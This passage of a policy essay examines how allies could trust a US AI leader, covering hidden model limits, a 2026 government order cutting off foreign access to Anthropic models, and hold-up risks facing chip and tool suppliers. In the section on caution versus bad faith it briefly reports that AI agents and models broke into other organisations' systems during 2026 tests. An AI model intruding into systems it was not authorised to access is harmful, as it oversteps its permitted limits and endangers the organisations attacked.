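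Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester sending random requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the limits at least once. A tester who asked only about AI development would trigger them much sooner but, without an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison, could not tell whether the limits had caused a poor answer.

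Within two days of the launch, Anthropic responded to protests by apologising and making the limits visible, which suggests good faith. But the protesters had read Anthropic's own disclosure, and a leader that wanted to cheat its partner would not publish one.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no specific details of the security concern, and covered the company's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the government allowed 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

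The order was possible because the models ran on computers Anthropic could control. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) contrasts this with the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because the software was soon freely available worldwide.

On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and the next day Fable 5 returned in every country where it had been on sale. Customers had been without it for almost three weeks, although they had done nothing wrong and Anthropic wanted to serve them.

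Americans got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the US government cleared it for more than 100 companies and institutions, which The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) described as American. Four days later, Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its international partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received Mythos 5 by 10 September, about 11 weeks after the American organisations and more than three months after Anthropic first offered it access. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but ENISA did not get it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). An unnamed source told its reporters that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received the new version either.

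Access seems to have depended on a country's relations with Washington and with each company, as well as on its status as an ally. The British institute tested an early version of Mythos in April, when Germany's cybersecurity agency could only hold talks about it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Three Japanese banks reportedly gained access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, while EU regulators were still without it, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. The same article reported that OpenAI was offering the EU its own latest model.

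Europe is responding much as it did to GPS. In June the EU proposed a law meant to ensure that its access to important AI does not depend on the discretion of foreign states.

### Caution or bad faith

Developers have serious reasons to hold these abilities back. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A criminal could use such a model as easily as a bank's security team could. AI agents from OpenAI and models from Anthropic already broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Blocking some harmless requests lets a company sell the rest of the model's abilities to everyone, which gives a partner more than releasing nothing would.

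A partner has trouble telling this caution from bad faith because both lead to the same restrictions. Suppose the partner thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is honest, and that an honest leader would withhold a hacking model 90% of the time, while a dishonest one always would. If the leader withholds the model, the partner's estimate that it is honest should fall only from 50% to 47%.

Withholding something harmless should be stronger evidence of dishonesty. If an honest leader would do this 10% of the time and a dishonest one 60%, the estimated chance that the leader is honest drops from 50% to 14%. But even this evidence is weak if an honest developer blocks many harmless requests as a precaution, as Anthropic did. If an honest leader would withhold something harmless 50% of the time, the estimate drops only to 45%.

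The June order shows how hard the judgment can be. The government acted after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order denied America's allies something they could have got from China. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, and officials may have known things they did not put in the letter. Neither foreign customers nor most Americans could have settled the matter. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

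Published rules would let a partner check whether the leader followed them. The United States has moved the other way. By August the government had reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models but had not made it public, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of what officials test for could help an attacker. But Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A partner therefore could not tell even what it was entitled to ask for.

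An independent inspector that both sides trusted could also help, although the leader would still choose which of its models to show. The inspector could privately test that model and the partner's, and report only the size of the gap and whether the stated danger was real.

The United States gave GPS users better evidence of its intentions than its word alone. In 1996 it committed to stop degrading the signal by 2006 and to review the practice every year from 2000. It stopped six years early. In 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the equipment for degrading the signal, so that a later president could not simply turn it back on. A leader in AI could likewise set an end date for each restriction and review it every year. To match the step taken with the new satellites, it would have to hand over the unrestricted model itself, and a leader that sincerely fears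 misuse has the most reason to refuse.

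## What allied suppliers of chips and tools risk

The partners best placed to hold the United States to a promise are those whose products its AI companies still need. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips in California, but a Taiwanese company manufactures them, using Dutch machines, Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. These suppliers can stop next month's deliveries, whereas Britain could not take back the research it had given the Americans. But they must also build expensive plants that suit only a few customers. This exposes them to what economists call hold-up, in which a buyer takes advantage of a supplier's specialised investment, which the supplier cannot recover, to force it to accept worse terms than they agreed.

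### How a buyer can exploit a finished plant

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with a printing press. The press costs its owner $5,500 a day, $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it, and a publisher agrees to pay that much. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer nearby would pay only $3,500. The publisher can say business is bad, cut its payment to just over $3,500, and still have its newspaper printed. If there were no other customer nearby, the owner would accept anything above $2,500, because moving the press elsewhere would earn him only $1,000 a day after running costs.

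Oliver Williamson described in 1975 how bargaining positions change after a contract is awarded. Many companies may compete for the contract at first, but once one of them has built equipment for a particular buyer, that supplier and the buyer have few alternatives to each other.

Suppose a chip plant costs 100 to build and would be worth 40 in any other use. The buyer promises payments worth 100 after running costs. Once the plant is built, the supplier is better off accepting anything above 40 than walking away, so the buyer can cut the payments by up to 60.

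A supplier that foresees this will want a higher price or will not build. If it sees a 25% chance that the buyer will pay only 40, it needs a promise of 120 to break even, and at a 50% chance it needs 160. A higher promise also gives the buyer more to gain by breaking it. The supplier could instead build a less specialised plant. If that plant were worth 80 elsewhere, a promise of about 107 would be enough at the 25% risk, but the plant would suit the buyer's needs less well. Klein and colleagues expect companies that fear hold-up to make fewer specialised investments and to buy standby equipment they would not otherwise want.

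The supplier can also exploit the buyer. A press owner who threatens to stop printing can do a newspaper great damage in one night, even if a court would later rule against him. Klein and colleagues think this is one reason newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can tolerate delays, usually do not.

American courts will enforce a chip supplier's contracts with its customers, but no contract stops the American government from changing tariffs or export rules after the supplier has built its plant. If the government has also promised the supplier's country a share in the benefits of AI, that country could lose on both the plant and the share.

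### How hard the suppliers are to replace

The AI supply chain depends on very few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chain have one to three companies, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters control have six to 59 manufacturers each. The American government acknowledges this dependence. In June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau argued that no single country controls every part of the chain (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

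The times in the table are rough, because they come from earlier projects and not from any attempt to replace a supplier that had cut off the United States.

| Input | Position of the main suppliers | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips (Taiwan) | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors | Four to five years for a new plant, longer for a rival to match TSMC |
| Lithography machines (Netherlands) | ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type | A decade or more |
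| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | SK Hynix and Samsung had about four-fifths of the market in 2025 | Three to five years |
| Chemicals and coating equipment (Japan) | Japanese companies supply about 90% of the light-sensitive coatings for the most advanced chips | Months to a few years for most chemicals, longer for equipment |

TSMC is the most experienced company in the industry and had American subsidies, but it still took about four and a half years to get from announcing its first Arizona plant in May 2020 to volume production there at the end of 2024. By then it was preparing to make chips in Taiwan that were two generations newer. The Arizona plant produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but they still had to go to Taiwan for the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors, but a customer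 that switched to them would have to adapt its designs and would probably get fewer working chips at first.

ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML delivered the first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with them only around 2019. China has had strong reasons to copy the machines since the Dutch government blocked their export to it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype running but had not yet made working chips with it, and that people close to the project thought 2030 a realistic date. However, a chipmaker that already owns ASML's machines could keep using them if ASML withheld new ones. Its expansion would slow, but its existing production would stop only if ASML also withheld spare parts and engineers.

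High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor quickly. The United States has its own maker, Micron, but the company produces most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. It broke ground on a plant in Idaho in 2022 and planned its first output there for 2027.

Suppliers that use their leverage give customers a reason to replace them. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers bought almost entirely from Japanese companies. Samsung and SK Hynix did not have to stop production. Korean companies learned to make more of the hydrogen fluoride that cleans and etches chips, and Samsung found another source of coatings in Belgium, though that plant was partly Japanese-owned. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, but some of the lost business did not return.

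### How leverage shrinks

A supplier's leverage depends on how much the leader would lose each month without the supplier's goods and how long it would need to replace them. Suppose the leader would lose 2 units of value a month, has a six-month stock, and needs 60 months to build a substitute. If the supplier cut it off, the leader would go without for 54 months and lose 108 units. If it owes the supplier 50 units, it is better off paying.

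If the supplier then moves half of its production to the leader's territory, where the leader can keep the plants running, a cut-off costs the leader only 54, and the promise barely holds. If AI also halves the time needed to design and build a substitute, the cost falls to 24 and the leader no longer has a selfish reason to pay.

AI may shorten some steps in replacing a supplier much more than others. A model could suggest thousands of new chemical coatings in a day, but engineers would still have to make them and test them on wafers. A substitute for ASML's machine would need extremely precise mirrors and lasers from factories that do not yet exist. An AI leader with capable robots might eventually build those factories, and it could start well before its partners knew how close it was to replacing them.

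A cut-off would also hurt the suppliers. If a supplier loses 1.5 a month by stopping, it gains from the threat only if the leader gives in within about 33 months. Semiconductors and other technology goods make up over 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Taiwan also buys most of its weapons from the United States, and American troops help to defend Japan and South Korea. Like West Germany with its gold in the 1960s, these partners might leave their leverage unused because they need protection.

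### Who controls a chokepoint

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why controlling a few points in an economic network gives a state so much power. Companies tend to connect to whichever company already has the most connections, because this is cheaper and everyone else is there. The network therefore comes to depend on a few hubs, which are hard to replace in the short run even if many users want to leave.

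A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The first term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. To do either, the state needs legal power over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that power. The United States and its allies together could cut banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies, but it lacked the institutions to order them to exclude another country.

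A state that controls a hub can disrupt trade between other countries, which sets this apart from ordinary dependence between a buyer and a seller. In 2020, for example, the United States barred chipmakers anywhere from using American tools or software to make chips designed by Huawei, a Chinese company. TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, stopped supplying Huawei that September.

ASML also depends on the United States, because the light source for its most advanced machines comes from a San Diego company it bought in 2013. If the Netherlands stopped sending machines to the United States, Washington could block exports of the light sources. Taiwan is vulnerable too, because its plants use American equipment and design software, and it earns much of its income from making chips that American companies designed.

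The sanctions expert Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that a state needs a near monopoly, not just market leadership, to control a chokepoint. His examples are Nvidia, which has more than 85% of the AI chip market, and China, which refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. By this standard, ASML and TSMC qualify, and the Korean memory makers fall a little short.

In October 2025, China showed that a supplier that is hard to replace can win concessions if it is willing to use its leverage. It announced broad new export controls on rare earths, and within a month it had agreed on a truce with the United States. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States cut some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have widened its own export restrictions. America's allies supply chips and tools that are at least as hard to replace, but they negotiated under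 very different conditions.

### The investment deals of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration imposed or threatened high tariffs on almost every country and offered lower rates to those that promised to invest in the United States. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan accepted these terms.

| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms signed | September 2025 | November 2025 | January and February 2026 |
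| Promised investment | $550 billion | $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding | $250 billion by companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees |
| General tariff rate | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Japan's memorandum with the United States lets the American president choose the projects that Japan will fund. Japan then has 45 business days to provide the money, and if it declines, the United States may raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The two governments share a project's income equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, after which 90% goes to the United States. South Korea accepted a similar division but limited its cash payments to $20 billion a year.

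Taiwan's companies will own what they build in the United States. TSMC alone is investing $265 billion in factories there, The Straits Times reported in November. Taiwan's government expects more investment to follow. *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (Taipei Times, 2026) put the additional plans announced in September at $20 billion, mainly for chips and AI servers.

In these deals, the partners build plants that they cannot take home, and the United States mostly promises not to raise tariffs, which it could still do later. Under the Taiwanese terms, a company building a plant in the United States may import chips equal to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying any special tariff on chips. When the plant is finished, the allowance drops to 1.5 times. The company's terms therefore get worse once it can no longer back out, though this is not hold-up in the strict sense,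 because Taiwan agreed to it in advance.

In January 2026 President Trump said he would raise the tariff on South Korean cars and other goods from the promised 15% to 25% because Korea's legislature had not yet approved the deal. Korea had not done everything it had promised, so the threat was partly enforcement. In February the Supreme Court struck down the administration's earlier worldwide tariffs, which removed much of the threat that had led the partners to make their deals. They kept to the deals anyway, knowing that Washington could impose new tariffs under other laws.

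In July the United States announced tariffs on imports from 60 economies, including a 10% duty on some Taiwanese goods, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). On 25 November it proposed rates of 20% to 40% for 14 trading partners, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. These rates would take effect only after a public hearing on 25 January 2027, and the US Trade Representative's office said it intended to cap them at the rates in existing deals.

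Taiwan expects the tariff cap to hold. Boursorama's *Taïwan se dit confiant quant au maintien des droits de douane* reported that its chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, said Washington wanted a new legal basis for its tariffs and did not mean to reopen the agreement. The ministry of economic affairs added that Taiwan had already secured most-favoured treatment under any future semiconductor tariff, according to UDN's *美232半導體關稅* (2026).

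The deals do benefit the partners. Under the November proposal, Vietnam would face a 35% tariff without an agreement and 20% with one, according to CNA's *Asian economies respond to Trump's new tariffs*. As of late November, the United States had also not clearly broken its promise to Taiwan. But it still needed TSMC, and most of the promised plants did not yet exist, so the promise will face a harder test once they are running.

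### When suppliers give up other customers

The United States has also pressed its suppliers to sell less to China. In February 2025, Bloomberg reported, American officials met their Japanese and Dutch counterparts to discuss stopping engineers at ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, from maintaining machines in China. That April the Netherlands extended its export controls to more measuring and inspection equipment. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

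Taiwan is going further because of its trade deal. In October 2026 its economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the government would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods and make it a crime to ship them to China without permission. He explained that Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*.

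Taiwan has its own security reasons to keep AI chips out of Chinese hands, but a supplier that gives up its second-best customer is easier to exploit. In the printing example, the publisher can take at most $2,000 a day while another customer would pay $3,500. If the publisher first persuades the owner never to print for that customer, it can take up to $3,000. In the earlier chip plant example, if a rule against selling to China reduced the plant's value in other uses from 40 to 20, the buyer could push the terms down by 80 instead of 60.

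A plant in the United States is exposed in the same way. TSMC can sell chips made in Arizona to customers in Europe or Asia only if the US government lets it export them.

### Pax Silica and the suspended British deal

The United States has vaguely promised its suppliers access to AI through Pax Silica, a group it founded in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The group grew from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had joined on 25 June. Taiwan takes part but has not signed, although its representatives and the Americans issued a joint statement of support.

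Pax Silica's members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, according to the founding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces in full. The full stack could include everything from chips to the best models, but the declaration gives no amounts, dates or prices, and it does not define a trusted partner. Members promise only to endeavor, so one that tried and failed to provide access would have kept its word. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration does not seem to bind its signatories as a treaty would.

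On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration promises working groups on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and the use of AI in key industries. Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands, the EU and Taiwan did not, so the signatories do not include the suppliers of the two inputs that are hardest to replace.

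The San Francisco text is much more specific about what members should protect than about what they will receive. It describes sensitive technologies whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage over the participants". It mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in its preamble, and has no procedure for a member that thinks another is withholding that access. The United States could therefore cite a fairly clear clause when asking a supplier to tighten its export controls, while a supplier asking for AI access would have to rely on a much weaker one.

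Britain has already seen how easily the United States can stop a technology agreement. The two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The United States suspended work on the deal that December, the same month Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration. Press reports attributed the suspension to American frustration over Britain's digital services tax and food standards, which had little to do with the deal. The United States could stop without breaching the deal because it was not legally binding and depended on progress in wider trade talks. Britain designs chips and has strong AI researchers, but losing anything it makes would not affect American AI companies as quickly as losing a shipment from TSMC.

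### What suppliers can do

An allied supplier's simplest defence is to keep the hardest production steps at home. In September 2025 the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested splitting production of chips for the American market evenly between the United States and Taiwan. Cheng said that Taiwan had not agreed and would not. Taiwan has also wanted TSMC to introduce new generations of chips at home before making them abroad. But in October 2026 Kung described plans for industrial parks in the United States that would hold a complete supply chain for AI hardware. If the plans succeeded, Taiwan would lose much of this protection.

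The United States has a good reason to want those parks, since a Chinese attack or blockade could cut off Taiwan's plants. Taiwan would therefore find it hard to argue that every transfer of production abroad is an attempt to weaken its position. It could agree to move production at a pace that matched what it received in return. Keeping some production steps at home works only while the leader cannot replace them, so it would probably fail soon after the leader became dominant.

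Suppliers can also ask for payment as they go. If the buyer of the plant in the earlier example pays 60 at the start, the supplier has only 40 of its own money at stake. The plant would be worth that much elsewhere, so the buyer can no longer exploit the supplier. But the buyer would then have to trust the supplier to finish the plant, so the two might prefer instalments during construction.

A country that wants a share in AI could ask for it in yearly instalments. It could supply machines in return for computing power or model weights delivered the same year, and stop if they did not arrive, so it would never lose more than one instalment. South Korea's limit of $20 billion a year protects it similarly, because after three years it would have paid at most $60 billion of the $200 billion it promised in cash.

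Suppliers paid this way keep any lasting benefits they have already received, but they have no claim on what the leader gains after it stops needing their machines.

Klein and colleagues expect companies to use joint ownership when equipment is very specialised, because an owner has no reason to exploit itself. ASML used a partial version in 2012, when Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of its shares and contributed €1.38 billion to its research, including work on extreme ultraviolet machines. The customers carried part of the risk before the machines worked, and exploiting ASML later would have hurt their own investment.

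However, shares do not always bring control. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart define ownership as the right to decide everything a contract leaves open, a right one side gains only as the other loses it. ASML's customers received shares without normal voting rights, so ASML kept control. A supplier that wanted a say over how an American AI company shared its products would need far more than a small stake, and the American government would probably block such a purchase. The government itself took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. Like the stakes in AI companies discussed earlier, joint ownership would last only as long as the leader respected foreign shareholders' rights.

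Acting together would help the smaller suppliers most. An AI chip needs every step in the supply chain, so a company that provides one cheap chemical can stop production as completely as TSMC can, but only until the leader finds a substitute. Suppose the leader owes a chemical supplier 20 and could replace it in 12 months. If the leader has a six-month stock and loses 2 a month after that runs out, a cut-off would make it lose only 12, less than it owes. If the chemical supplier and the chipmaker from the earlier example stopped together, the leader would lose 108, more than the 70 it owes them.

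The suppliers have not acted together. Samsung competes with TSMC for customers, Japan and South Korea had a trade dispute in 2019, and each government negotiated its tariff deal alone. The United States promised South Korea chip tariff terms no worse than those it gives a comparable exporter, which in practice means Taiwan. This protects South Korea if Taiwan gets a better deal, but it does not commit either country to help the other. Pax Silica includes most of the suppliers, but the United States leads it, so it is a poor place to plan joint action against an American breach.

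A group of suppliers would also lose its power once the leader could make everything itself, unless it had already used that power to gain something more lasting. For example, its members could refuse to make AI chips without the operating licences described earlier. They would then keep some power for a time after the leader stopped buying from them. They are unusually well placed to insist on this because the chips pass through their factories.
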